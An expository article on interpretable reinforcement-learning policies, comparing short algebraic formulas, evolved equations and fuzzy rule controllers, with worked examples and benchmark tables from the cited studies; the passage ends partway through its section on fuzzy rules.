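# Formula, fuzzy-rule and logical-rule policies in reinforcement learning: what they can express and how readable they are

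## Policies a person can read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and enters a new state. Its policy is the function it uses to choose an action based on the current state. In most agents today the policy is a neural network, which people cannot read. A smaller group of researchers instead writes the policy in a symbolic language, as a short algebraic formula, a set of fuzzy if-then rules, or a set of logical rules over named facts about the state.

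A toy task fixes the terms. A point slides along a line. Two features (named quantities that describe the state) give its position y, which is zero at the centre, and its velocity v. The agent can push left (a = −1) or right (a = 1), and the reward is larger the closer the point is to the centre. A push that helps now may carry the point past the centre three steps later, so the agent cannot simply chase the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

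R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. One policy is better than another if its return is higher on average, over the possible starting states and any randomness in the environment. The agent does not know beforehand how the environment responds to its actions or which states bring reward, so it has to learn this by acting or from records of earlier actions.

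Position and velocity are continuous, so no table can list the right action for every state, as one could for a task with a few hundred states. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason the field relies on function approximators, most commonly neural networks. A network turns the features into an action through layers of weighted sums, often with many thousands of weights, and a single weight rarely has a meaning anyone could state. An engineer can run the network on any state and see which action it picks, but it is hard to tell from the weights what it will do in other states.

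### Why anyone wants one

The case for readable policies is older than the present dominance of deep networks. In 2012 Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues, in *Policy Search in a Space of Simple Closed-form Formulas*, asked why reinforcement learning had so much trouble leaving the laboratory, and suspected that black-box policies were part of the answer. They counted ensembles of regression trees and weighted sums of basis functions among the black boxes, along with neural networks. They gave three reasons for preferring a policy that people can interpret:

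- People are often unsure of their model of the system. An algorithm with strong theoretical guarantees can still produce a doubtful policy if the model behind it is wrong, and understanding the policy would ease some of that distrust.
- Turning a real problem into states, actions and rewards involves arbitrary choices. What the designers really want is a policy with certain desirable properties, and they can establish such properties far more easily for a readable policy than for a black box.
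- Some decisions raise ethical, ideological or political questions, and people then need to understand how the policy reached them. Medical treatment is the main example.

Reading a policy provides a check that does not depend on its return. This is useful in the situation that Maes and colleagues describe, where the return comes from a simulation that its users doubt, or from a reward function that somebody chose partly for convenience. A high return is then weak evidence that the policy will do well. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective differs from what matters in deployment. It also points out that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already deserves trust and interpretability adds nothing. That objection would defeat the argument from trust if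 the return were always a reliable measure of how well a policy does.

Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, add legal and operational motives. After an accident, someone has to assign responsibility. Before deployment, engineers want to see whether decisions rest on meaningful or spurious relations, and to correct any faults they find. *Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Controllers using Particle Swarm Optimization and Genetic Programming* (2018) names the control of wind and gas turbines as a typical industrial setting where people want policies they can interpret and control. Experts could in principle write such policies by hand, but this requires a detailed mathematical model of the plant, which does not exist for many plants.

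### Formula, fuzzy rule, logical rule

The sliding point can serve for the first of the languages. An algebraic policy for it is the formula

−a(y + v)

which gives each action a score. The policy takes the action with the highest score, and a formula used in this way is an index function. Suppose y = 0.4 and v = −0.1. Pushing left scores 0.3 and pushing right scores −0.3, so the policy pushes left. In fact the whole policy reduces to one line: push left when y is greater than −v, and right when it is smaller. Maes and colleagues found exactly this formula by an automatic search over small expressions, for a benchmark with the same two features and two actions. Other formulas skip the scoring and compute the action itself, which suits tasks where the action is a quantity such as a force or a transmission power.

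A fuzzy policy for the same task, if the push may take any value between −1 and 1, could consist of two rules:

IF the point is far to the right THEN push −1
IF the point is far to the left THEN push 1

"Far to the right" has no sharp boundary, so a membership function gives each position a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fits that description. This number is the rule's firing strength. If the first rule fires at 0.6 and the second at 0.2, averaging their two pushes, weighted by firing strength, gives −0.5, a moderate push to the left.

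Logical rules are crisp: the condition is either true or false. "IF y > 0 AND v > 0 THEN push left" is a crisp rule. The more powerful kind, the first-order rule, has variables that range over objects. For a task in which an agent has to take apart stacks of blocks, one might write

move(X, table) ← on(X, Y), clear(X)

which reads: if block X stands on some other block Y, and nothing stands on X, move X to the table. The rule covers three blocks or three hundred without any change. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, learned first-order policies for block-moving and cliff-walking tasks, and report near-optimal performance along with good generalisation to problem sizes other than those of training. Usage of the term is loose, though. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a framework for automating mobile radio networks, describes its IF-THEN rules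 as first-order logic and illustrates them with the condition CQI < 5, where CQI is a measure of signal quality. A condition like that contains no variable over objects, and on the stricter usage a rule built only from such conditions is just a crisp rule.

The word "formula" is also ambiguous. Maes and colleagues use algebraic formulas, built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum, maximum, a few unary operations such as square root and logarithm, the variables of the task, and the constants 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Their grammar has no "and", "or", "not" or predicates, and each formula evaluates to a number. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) instead uses logical formulas, which are true or false of a state-action pair, and the policy picks uniformly at random among the actions for which its formula is true. The two kinds overlap in some later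 policies described by Glanois and colleagues, whose operators include "if", "and" and "or" as well as arithmetic ones.

Policies for the same task can be written in different forms. In *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) learned both fuzzy controllers and algebraic equations from the same recorded data for the cart-pole benchmark, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright.

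### Explanations after the fact, trees and programs

All of these policies differ from an explanation of a policy. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretability" for a passive quality of the model, and "explainability" for an external procedure, usually applied after training, that gives some insight into a still-opaque model. The distinction is useful, but many papers use the two words interchangeably, as Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) note in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*.

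Explanations after the fact include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered for a decision, and sentences that give a reason for an action. Milani and colleagues warn that such sentences can be plausible without being valid, in which case they raise trust without justification. Another common method is distillation, which trains a simpler policy to imitate a network that already performs well. If the network stays in control, the simple policy is only a surrogate, an approximation that may fail in situations the imitation data did not cover. If the simple policy replaces the network, people can read the policy that actually chooses the actions, and any gap between the two affects performance rather than the accuracy of the explanation.

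Decision trees and programs are closely related to rule sets. A decision tree tests one feature at each node and gives an action at each leaf, so each path from root to leaf is a crisp rule. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019), for example, learns a tree that serves directly as the policy. Programs add loops and sequences of instructions. Milani and colleagues note that trees divide the state space only along the axes, cannot reason approximately, and are poorly suited to gradient-based learning. They name algebraic expressions, fuzzy controllers and certain logical formulations as alternatives that ease these problems.

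*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the broadest count of work on interpretable policies. It reviews over 250 papers published up to 2024 and classes 88 of them as building such a policy.

| Form of the policy | Learned directly | Surrogate for an opaque policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical policy | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
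| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |

(The surrogate column adds up to 35, although the survey gives its total as 34.) Rules account for 14 works, twelve learned directly and two surrogates, and equations account for six, including the work of Maes and colleagues. Saulières divides the twelve directly learned rule policies into four that use fuzzy rules and eight that use first-order logic. Most of the logical ones build on differentiable inductive logic programming, which learns weighted rules with the gradient methods used to train neural networks. The two surrogates fit neither type because their rules assign an action, or a small model that computes one, to a region of the state space or to a typical state.

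These numbers show proportions within one survey, and I would be wrong to call them a census of the field.

Saulières drew the papers from twelve earlier surveys, their references, and searches for words such as "interpretable" and "transparent", so work on fuzzy control that doesn't use those terms could easily be missing. The cutoff also excludes recent methods. For example, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate each action's return by adding up the outputs of many rules, and report results that match or exceed those of standard deep methods in seven classic environments.

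### Expressiveness, simulatability, auditing

People value symbolic policies for at least three properties, and a policy language can do well on one and badly on another. Writers often praise several at once. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, calls symbolic policies transparent, verifiable and better suited to debugging and auditing, as though these came together.

Expressiveness describes which policies a language can represent, exactly or approximately, and at what size. It is a property of the language and doesn't depend on how a policy is learned. For example, the formula for the sliding point switches its action from left to right at the slanted line y = −v. A decision tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate that line with a staircase.

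Simulatability is how easily a person can work out by hand which action a policy takes in a given state. Lipton asks whether someone could step through every calculation in reasonable time. He concludes that no class of model passes automatically, because an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Glanois and colleagues agree that simulatability depends on size. Yet their overview labels directly learned decision trees "simulatable" and formulas, fuzzy controllers and logical rules only "decomposable", meaning that each part makes sense by itself. A five-symbol formula is surely easier to work through than a deep tree, so those labels are best treated as approximate. Researchers can also test simulatability on people, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

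Auditing a policy means establishing what it does in every state it may encounter, including states nobody tested, whereas simulatability concerns only one state at a time. For the sliding point, auditing is no harder than simulating, because one line describes the policy everywhere, but the difference grows quickly with the size of the policy. In a full decision tree ten levels deep, a person needs only ten tests to find the action for a given state, but the tree has 1,024 leaves, and any of them may hold an action that should never occur.

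## Short algebraic formulas as policies

The formula for the sliding point, −a(y + v), came from a search through about 1.5 million candidates. Maes and colleagues generated every formula of up to six symbols in a small algebraic language, removed the duplicates, and tested the rest in a simulator. They treat readability as a length limit, K, which the designer sets before the search starts. They then search for the policy with the highest return among those whose description length (the number of symbols in the shortest formula that produces the policy) is at most K. They took this measure from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of an object's shortest description. They concede that the measure depends on the language, so a low number doesn't guarantee that an expert will understand the policy.

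### How a formula chooses an action

For an index function F, with x the current state and u any available action, the policy is

π(x) = the action u with the highest F(x, u)

If several actions tie, the policy picks one of them at random. Standard reinforcement learning also often chooses the action with the highest score, but its score estimates the return that will follow each action. A formula's score need not estimate anything, because only the ranking of the actions matters, so many formulas give the same policy. For example, any formula that rises with the next reward and depends on nothing else gives the greedy policy, which takes the largest immediate reward.

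The grammar allows arithmetic, minimum, maximum and five unary operators: square root, logarithm, absolute value, negation and inverse. Every operator, variable and constant counts as one symbol. The sliding-point formula, written as (−y − v)a, has six symbols: three variables, a multiplication, a subtraction and a negation. Maes and colleagues chose the five constants (1, 2, 3, 5 and 7) so that small formulas could produce as many different numbers as possible. Writing any other number takes extra symbols.

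They ran the search in two settings. Without lookahead, a formula may use only the current state and the action. With one-step lookahead, a simulator first tries each action for one step, and the formula may also use the resulting reward r and the next state, marked with a prime (y′, v′). For the sliding point, this raises the number of variables from three to six. The finished policy also needs a simulator for every decision, which makes it harder to understand the policy from the formula alone.

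### From 106,856 formulas to one policy

For the sliding point, which Maes and colleagues call the Linear Point benchmark, there are 106,856 formulas of up to five symbols without lookahead. They drew 100 states at random and recorded which action each formula chose in each state, discarding formulas that divided by zero or took the logarithm of a negative number. They then grouped the formulas that chose the same actions in all 100 states and kept only the shortest in each group, which left 907 candidate policies. With up to six symbols, the same procedure reduced 1,533,456 formulas to 8,419.

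The grouping is approximate because two policies may agree on 100 states and differ elsewhere. Maes and colleagues say grouping cuts the number of candidates by up to three or four orders of magnitude, but in their own counts the factor ranges from 8 to about 300, depending on the task and setting.

They then treated the choice among the remaining policies as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays among them. Each candidate policy is one machine, or arm, and a play is one run of that policy from a random starting state. After playing every arm once, the algorithm always plays the arm with the highest value of

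average return so far + 2 / (number of plays so far)

The second term favours policies with few plays and shrinks as plays add up. Most formulas perform badly as policies, so the algorithm can drop them early and use its plays on the few good ones. Maes and colleagues allowed one million plays for K = 5 and ten million for K = 6. They used the constant 2 for every task, although returns range from thousandths in one task to billions in another. Unless they rescaled the returns, the second term had little effect where returns were huge and far outweighed them where they were tiny.

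For the sliding point without lookahead, the best formula of up to five symbols was |v − a|. Since a is either −1 or 1, this score is higher for the push that opposes the velocity, so the policy only brakes and ignores the position. It scored 4.827. The six-symbol search found (−y − v)a, which scored 5.642. It reduces to the rule

a = −sign(y + v)

One can read y + v as the position the point would reach after one unit of time at its present velocity, and the policy pushes against that position. With lookahead, the five-symbol formula |1/(y + v′)| was enough to reach the same score. It selects the push that brings the sum of the present position and the next velocity closest to zero.

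The search was slow on the 1.9 GHz processor that Maes and colleagues used. With lookahead, the search on the sliding point problem took about one hour for K = 5 and 14 hours for K = 6. The longest search, for balancing a bicycle with K = 6 and lookahead, took about 17 days. It had 1,204,809 candidate policies, so ten million plays averaged about eight per policy.

### Six benchmarks

The other five tasks are "Left or Right", in which the agent moves along a line under random disturbances; driving a car up a hill; swinging up an acrobot, a pendulum with two links; balancing a bicycle; and scheduling two drugs for a simulated HIV patient. Maes and colleagues compared the formulas with random actions and with planners that simulate every action sequence to a fixed depth and take the first action of the best one. They also quoted published scores for fitted Q iteration, which estimates the return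 of each action from a fixed batch of recorded steps. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Task | Random | Depth 1 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Fitted Q iteration | K = 5 | K = 5, lookahead | K = 6 | K = 6, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Point | 3.881 | 3.870 | 5.341 | 5.622 | – | 4.827 | 5.642 | 5.642 | 5.642 |
| Left or Right | 36.03 | 60.34 | 60.39 | 60.45 | 64.3 | 64.04 | 64.27 | 64.28 | 64.32 |
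| Car on the Hill | −0.387 | −0.511 | −0.338 | −0.116 | 0.29 | 0.101 | 0.248 | 0.174 | 0.282 |
| Acrobot (thousandths) | 0.127 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | 44.7 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.238 | 15.7 |
| Bicycle | −0.17 | −0.359 | −0.358 | – | 0 | −0.00107 | 0 | −0.00036 | 0 |
| HIV (millions) | 2.193 | 1.911 | 2,442 | 3,023 | 4,160 | 5.232 | 3,744 | 5.217 | 3,744 |

With K = 6, formulas beat the depth-10 planner both with and without lookahead on four of the six tasks, although Maes and colleagues report this for all the benchmarks. On HIV, the best six-symbol formula without lookahead scored 5.217 million and the planner 3,023 million, almost 580 times as much. The bicycle task has no depth-10 score for comparison. In their slides on the same work, Maes and colleagues claim only that each task has at least one simple formula that beats the planner. That is right for five tasks. On the bicycle, the lookahead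 formulas reach 0, the highest possible return, so no planner could do better.

The HIV failure has a simple cause. An action has two parts, one for each drug, and the best five-symbol formula without lookahead mentions only the first drug, so the policy gives or withholds the second at random. Maes and colleagues blame the limit of five symbols, but the best six-symbol formula also mentions only the first drug, and it scored slightly lower. With lookahead the formula doesn't have to mention the drugs at all, because the simulated next state already reflects them:

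√E′ / ln(T₁′)

E is the concentration of the immune cells that respond to HIV, and T₁ is the concentration of healthy cells that the virus infects. The policy picks the treatment that strengthens the immune response without leaving the virus too many cells to infect. It reached 90% of the score of fitted Q iteration, whose policy took up 2 GB of memory.

Fitted Q iteration did about as well as the formulas on Left or Right and the bicycle, slightly better on the car, and nearly three times as well on the acrobot. Maes and colleagues warn that these comparisons favour the formulas, because the formula search could simulate the system without limit while fitted Q iteration had only a fixed sample.

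Small differences in the table also mean little. The best Left or Right formula in the lookahead setting, u/(x − √7), contains no simulated quantity, so the search without lookahead could have found it too, but it returned u/(x − √5) instead. Under both formulas, the agent moves right when x is above a threshold and left when it is below. The square roots are the simplest way to write a threshold between 2 and 3 with the constants available.

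The formulas make it easy to see why a policy is weak. For the car, the best six-symbol formula without lookahead is u(√7 − s), where s is the speed and u is a push of −4 or 4. This policy pushes right unless the speed exceeds about 2.65. An engineer can see at once from the formula that the policy doesn't use the car's position.

### Evolving equations against a world model

Enumeration does not go far. One more symbol multiplied the number of formulas for the sliding point by 14. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, object that Maes and colleagues have to create every candidate before testing any, so the effort explodes when a task needs a longer formula. They also note that industry rarely has exact simulators. Their own method needs only recorded data from the system, and it builds equations gradually:

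1. Collect transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. For mountain car (an underpowered car on a hill) and cart-pole, Hein and colleagues recorded 10,000 transitions under random actions.
2. Train neural networks on these data to predict how each state variable changes. Together they form a world model, a learned simulator.
3. Generate random equations, up to 1,000 at a time, and store each one as a tree with operators at the nodes and variables or numbers at the leaves.
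4. Run every equation as a policy on the world model from a fixed set of starting states. Its average return is its fitness.
5. Build the next generation. Crossover, which swaps branches between two fit equations, supplies 45% of it, and new random equations supply 30%. The rest are unchanged copies, algebraically simplified copies, and copies with slightly altered numbers. Then repeat from step 4, for 1,000 generations.

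This technique is called genetic programming. These equations compute the action directly, and their constants can take any value, rather than one of five fixed values. The operators also include "and", "or", "if", comparisons and the S-shaped function tanh.

The search returns the best equation at each level of complexity, so an expert can decide how much extra complexity to accept for a better return. Complexity is a weighted count of symbols. Variables, numbers, addition, subtraction and multiplication count as 1 each, division as 2, "and", "or", tanh and absolute value as 4 each, and "if" as 5. Hein and colleagues took the weights from Eureqa, a commercial program for fitting equations to data, and say that domain experts can change them to suit what they find readable.

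They tested the method on mountain car, cart-pole and the industrial benchmark, a simulated plant with three control inputs, delayed effects and a partly hidden state. For each task they also trained a neural-network policy on the same world model. For mountain car, the network's penalty on that model was 41.0 (lower is better), and evolved equations of complexity 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8. Written out as an equation, the network would have a complexity of 1,581. Even the simplest equation, which sets the push equal to the car's velocity, got the car to the top, though it took longer. For cart-pole, the network's penalty was 27.1, and equations of complexity 13 or more had a median of 27.5 or lower. Ten independent runs used the same variables in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that the search had not just found one good equation by luck.

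The ranking changed when Hein and colleagues ran the policies on the real benchmark dynamics instead of the world model. From complexity 11 upwards, the typical cart-pole equation did better than the network, and equations also beat the network on the industrial benchmark, where the network's result was 43,617. They conclude that the networks had learned to exploit errors in the world model and that the equations were too simple to do so. However, both "real" systems were also simulations, and each task had only one network policy for comparison.

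### Why copying a good policy works worse

A possible shortcut is to train a neural network first, record which actions it takes, and look for a short equation that reproduces them. Fitting an equation to data is called symbolic regression, and here it serves as a form of distillation. Hein and colleagues tried this with genetic programming, using the error between the equation's action and the network's action as the fitness.

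It worked almost as well as direct search on mountain car. On cart-pole it gave worse policies at nearly every level of complexity, and the results varied much more from run to run. On the industrial benchmark it performed very poorly.

In 2023 Guo, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression*, compared policies from imitation with two methods that search for a high return. One is their own, ESPL, and the other is deep symbolic policy (DSP), an earlier method. The imitation policies came from the best available network for each task. These are average rewards per episode:

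| Task | Imitation | DSP | ESPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 211.82 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain car | 95.16 | 99.11 | 94.02 |
| Pendulum | −1,206.9 | −155.4 | −151.72 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 637.2 | 9,149.9 | 9,359.9 |
| Pendulum swing-up | −19.21 | 891.9 | 890.36 |
| Lunar lander | 56.08 | 261.36 | 283.56 |
| Hopper | 47.35 | 2,122.4 | 2,442.48 |
| Bipedal walker | −110.77 | 311.78 | 309.43 |

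Mountain car is again the exception. Imitation did far worse on every other task, even cart-pole, where regression on the network's actions failed to find a good short formula although ESPL found one, 17.17s₃ + 1.2s₄. Here s₃ is the angle of the pole and s₄ is its angular velocity.

This is probably because the two methods optimise different things. A short equation cannot match a network in every state, and regression does not weight errors by how much they reduce reward. Even a small error in a critical state can let the pole fall. The equation's errors also lead it into states that the network never visited, where there are no data to imitate. Hein and colleagues add that the network's outputs may be highly non-linear, which makes them hard to fit even when a simple policy would work.

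Imitation can still succeed on an easy task. In *Optimal control via reinforcement learning with symbolic policy approximation* (2017), regression turned a policy derived from a value function into an equation for controlling a robot arm with one joint. The equation performed at least as well as the original policy and gave much smoother control signals. The formula can also be fitted during the network's training instead of afterwards. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) does this with genetic programming, using the probabilities the network assigns to its actions.

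### Later symbolic policies

DSP, the method in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021), uses a recurrent neural network to generate formulas symbol by symbol. Each formula runs as a policy, and its return serves as the reward for training the generator. The training is "risk-seeking", meaning it concentrates on the best formulas in each batch rather than the average one, because the user needs only one good formula. When an action has several components, such as the torques on a robot's joints, searching for all the formulas at once would be too hard. DSP then starts from a trained network that controls every component and replaces the network's outputs with formulas one at a time.

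The 2021 work reports that its formulas outperformed seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms on average across eight environments. But in a later comparison by Guo and colleagues, DSP had an average rank of 4.6, behind ESPL at 3.5 and two standard deep methods, SAC at 3.0 and TD3 at 2.9. That comparison used the best of three training runs for each of the seven algorithms.

DSP also needs about two million episodes for each task with a single action component. ESPL needed 500 for the same tasks, because it makes the formula trainable by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. It starts with a network whose units compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients, and whose weights serve as the formula's constants. Each connection has a probability of being kept. Training lowers these probabilities while improving the return, until only a few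 connections remain and the network can be read as an equation. A penalty keeps the units' inputs away from unsafe values, such as divisors near zero.

ESPL's policy for the pendulum is −(4.27s₁ + 0.62)(1.9s₂ + 0.42s₃). For the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the formula for the third joint is much longer. It is a fraction whose numerator and denominator each contain an exponential of a product of two sums. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability declines as tasks become more complex. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same trade-off in video games, where harder games led to larger expressions that used more objects on the screen.

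In that work, a separate detector finds the objects, and the formula uses them to choose an action. One policy, learned for the game Adventure Island 3 with a neural network as teacher, scored 3,250 there and 1,950 in Adventure Island 2 without retraining. The teacher scored 3,000 in the first game and no more than 150 in the second. This result comes from a single pair of games, but it fits the finding of Hein and colleagues that simple formulas can hold up better when conditions change. However, the formula explains only how the action is chosen from the detected objects, so it does not reveal the detector's mistakes.

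All of these formulas use only what the agent observes at present, or a fixed window of the past. That is a serious limit when something important is hidden. If an agent can see the position of an oscillating weight but not its velocity, the same position may call for opposite actions. De Vries, Keemink and van Gerven (2024), in *Discovering Dynamic Symbolic Policies with Genetic Programming*, gave formulas a memory, in the form of extra variables whose rates of change have formulas of their own. For an acrobot with hidden velocities, their search found

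push = 1.87m₁ + cos(m₂)
rate of change of m₁ = 2.06θ
rate of change of m₂ = θ − 2.68

where θ is the angle of the first link and m₁ and m₂ are the memory variables. No formula without memory solved this task. For the oscillating weight, the best formula without memory ignored the measured position altogether and set a constant push that depended only on the target.

Memory makes the search much harder because the method has to evolve several equations that work together. De Vries and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times. The best formulas with memory beat the best neural networks with memory in three of seven experiments, but some runs produced policies worse than any formula without memory. To work out the next action, a person also needs the current values of m₁ and m₂, which depend on everything the agent has observed so far.

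The most recent example, *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents a symbolic policy that adjusts the settings of an optimisation algorithm while it runs. The researchers trained a deep reinforcement learning agent, studied which parameters mattered and how the agent adjusted them, and wrote the symbolic policy by hand. They then tuned it with an automatic tool, SMAC3. Both the handwritten and the tuned versions beat all existing baselines on problems of sizes up to 40,000. The readable policy also generalised across problems, unlike the network's policy, which was tied to particular ones.

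## Fuzzy rules as policies

The formula for the sliding point reverses its push as soon as the point crosses a line. Fuzzy rules usually change the action gradually, because a rule can partly apply. *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) introduced the mathematics for this. It observed that many useful classes have no exact boundary. Dogs are clearly animals and rocks clearly are not, but starfish and bacteria are doubtful cases. It is also doubtful whether 10 belongs to the class of numbers "much greater than 1".

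A fuzzy set replaces the sharp boundary of an ordinary set with a membership function. For "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a grade of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a choice precise but subjective. The grade of 0.2 means that 10 fits the description poorly. It is not a probability, because nothing about the number 10 is uncertain.

Many rules have several conditions, such as "the point is far to the right AND it is moving right quickly". Zadeh defined "and" as the smaller of the two grades, and also defined a product that multiplies them. If the position fits at 0.6 and the velocity at 0.5, the rule's firing strength is 0.5 under the first definition and 0.3 under the second. The lecture notes in TU Delft's *Knowledge-Based Control Systems* explain that repeating a condition changes the result only under the product. A condition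 that holds at 0.6 then counts as 0.36 if it appears twice, so overlapping conditions weaken the rule.

### Fuzzy and numeric conclusions

The conclusion of a rule can be fuzzy as well. Rules of this type go back to a controller for a small steam engine. Mamdani and Assilian built it from a human operator's rules of thumb and described it in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1975, reprinted 1999). Under one rule, the controller made a big cut in heat if the pressure was far too high and was not already falling fairly fast.

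Mamdani and Assilian's experiment began as a study of machine learning. According to *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw, 1985), their learning program could not find a control strategy from scratch before the engine ran out of water, so they gave it the operator's rules as a starting point. Those rules compared well with a carefully tuned conventional controller, and further learning only made them worse.

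A small example from TU Delft shows how Mamdani's method works. Three rules set the heating power of a burner:

IF the flow is low THEN the power is low
IF the flow is OK THEN the power is high
IF the flow is high THEN the power is low

At a flow of 2, the membership functions give 0 for "low", 1 for "OK" and 0.1 for "high". Each rule's conclusion is a fuzzy set over the possible powers:

| Power (watts) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
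|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| "High" | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Combined, at a flow of 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

The method caps each conclusion at the firing strength of its rule. The second rule fires fully, so "high" keeps its grades, while the third rule fires at 0.1, so no grade of "low" can exceed 0.1. The method then takes the larger grade at each power, which gives the bottom row. Averaging the powers, weighted by these grades, gives about 77 watts. This last step, which turns a fuzzy set into one number, is called defuzzification.

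Takagi and Sugeno (1985), in *Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control*, kept the fuzzy conditions but replaced the fuzzy conclusion with a linear function of the inputs, as in "IF the velocity is high THEN push 0.5v + 0.2". In the simplest case the function is just a number. The action is then the weighted average of the rules' numbers:

action = (m₁o₁ + m₂o₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

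Here m₁ is the firing strength of the first rule and o₁ is the number in its conclusion. TU Delft treats rules with plain numbers as a special case of both types, since a number is also a fuzzy set with one member. But the methods differ slightly when two active rules recommend the same number, because this average counts both rules and Mamdani's method uses only the stronger one. Plain numbers are the easiest conclusions to read. With a linear conclusion, the reader has to work out a small formula for every rule before averaging.

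### Two rules by hand

Suppose a policy has one feature, a velocity s, and two rules:

IF s is around −1 THEN push −1
IF s is around 1 THEN push 1

A common way to define "around" is a Gaussian membership function, a bell-shaped curve with a centre c and a width σ:

m(s) = exp(−(s − c)² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 on both sides. With both widths set to 1, a velocity of 0.5 gives these firing strengths:

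m₁ = exp(−(0.5 + 1)² / 2) = exp(−1.125) = 0.325
m₂ = exp(−(0.5 − 1)² / 2) = exp(−0.125) = 0.882

The weighted average is (−0.325 + 0.882) / (0.325 + 0.882) = 0.462, a moderate push in the direction of travel.

The two rules also have an exact formula. If we multiply out the squares, both firing strengths contain the factor exp(−(s² + 1)/2). The first rule multiplies it by e⁻ˢ and the second by eˢ. The common factor cancels in the average, which leaves

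action = (eˢ − e⁻ˢ) / (eˢ + e⁻ˢ) = tanh(s)

This is the S-shaped function tanh, which rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 when s is 0. With centres at −c and c and a shared width σ, the same steps give tanh(cs/σ²). Moving the centres apart or making the curves narrower therefore makes the policy switch more sharply.

The formula makes it clear, as the rules do not, that the second rule, about velocities "around 1", controls the action at every high velocity. At a velocity of 5, this rule fires at only 0.0003, but the first rule fires far less, and only the ratio between them matters in a weighted average. The action is therefore tanh(5), or 0.9999, which is almost the strongest push possible.

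### Fuzzy learners of the 1990s

Early fuzzy reinforcement learning kept an expert's rules and learned the values attached to them. Ordinary Q-learning stores a table of estimated returns for each action in each state, which is impossible when states are continuous. Glorennec's fuzzy Q-learning of 1994 instead stores estimates for a few candidate actions in each rule. *The impact of surplus sharing on the outcomes of specific investments* (2023), an economic simulation that uses the method, points out that this makes the table small. With nine rules and five actions per rule, for example, it has 45 entries. A single experience can also update every rule that fires, which speeds up learning.

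Fuzzy actor-critic methods use one set of rules, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the return from the current state. After each step, the learner compares the critic's estimate with the reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state, and uses the difference to adjust both sets. *A Three-Dimensional Pursuit-Evasion Game Based on Fuzzy Actor-Critic Learning Algorithm* (2025) describes a version with Takagi–Sugeno rules in both the actor and the critic. The actor learns more slowly than the critic, which keeps learning stable.

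GARIC, an early actor-critic system, had to learn by trial and error on the system it controlled. According to *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025), both GARIC and fuzzy Q-learning also assumed that experts could supply the fuzzy sets and rules. Research on both approaches continues. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) builds on a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating returns. That method allows rules to have fuzzy conclusions and gives each rule a weight that represents its reliability.

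### Learning rules without touching the plant

In *Particle Swarm Optimization for Generating Interpretable Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Hein, Hentschel and colleagues (2017) learned fuzzy rules from recorded data alone, because trial and error on an industrial plant can be dangerous. The work on evolved equations also used only recorded data. Earlier methods for training fuzzy controllers automatically needed either examples of correct actions or a scoring formula written by an expert.

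In the method of Hein and colleagues, each rule has a Gaussian condition on every feature and a plain number as its conclusion. For rule i and D features, the firing strength is the product of D bell curves:

mᵢ(s) = exp(−(s₁ − cᵢ₁)² / 2σᵢ₁²) × … × exp(−(s_D − cᵢ_D)² / 2σᵢ_D²)

The policy passes the weighted average through tanh:

π(s) = tanh(α × (m₁o₁ + … + m_C o_C) / (m₁ + … + m_C))

C is the number of rules and α sets the slope. The outer tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, so it has to be scaled up for a task with forces of up to 10 newtons. In the example above, the average of 0.462 becomes 0.432 with α = 1 and 0.980 with α = 5. A large α therefore turns a gradual policy into one that mostly pushes at full strength one way or the other.

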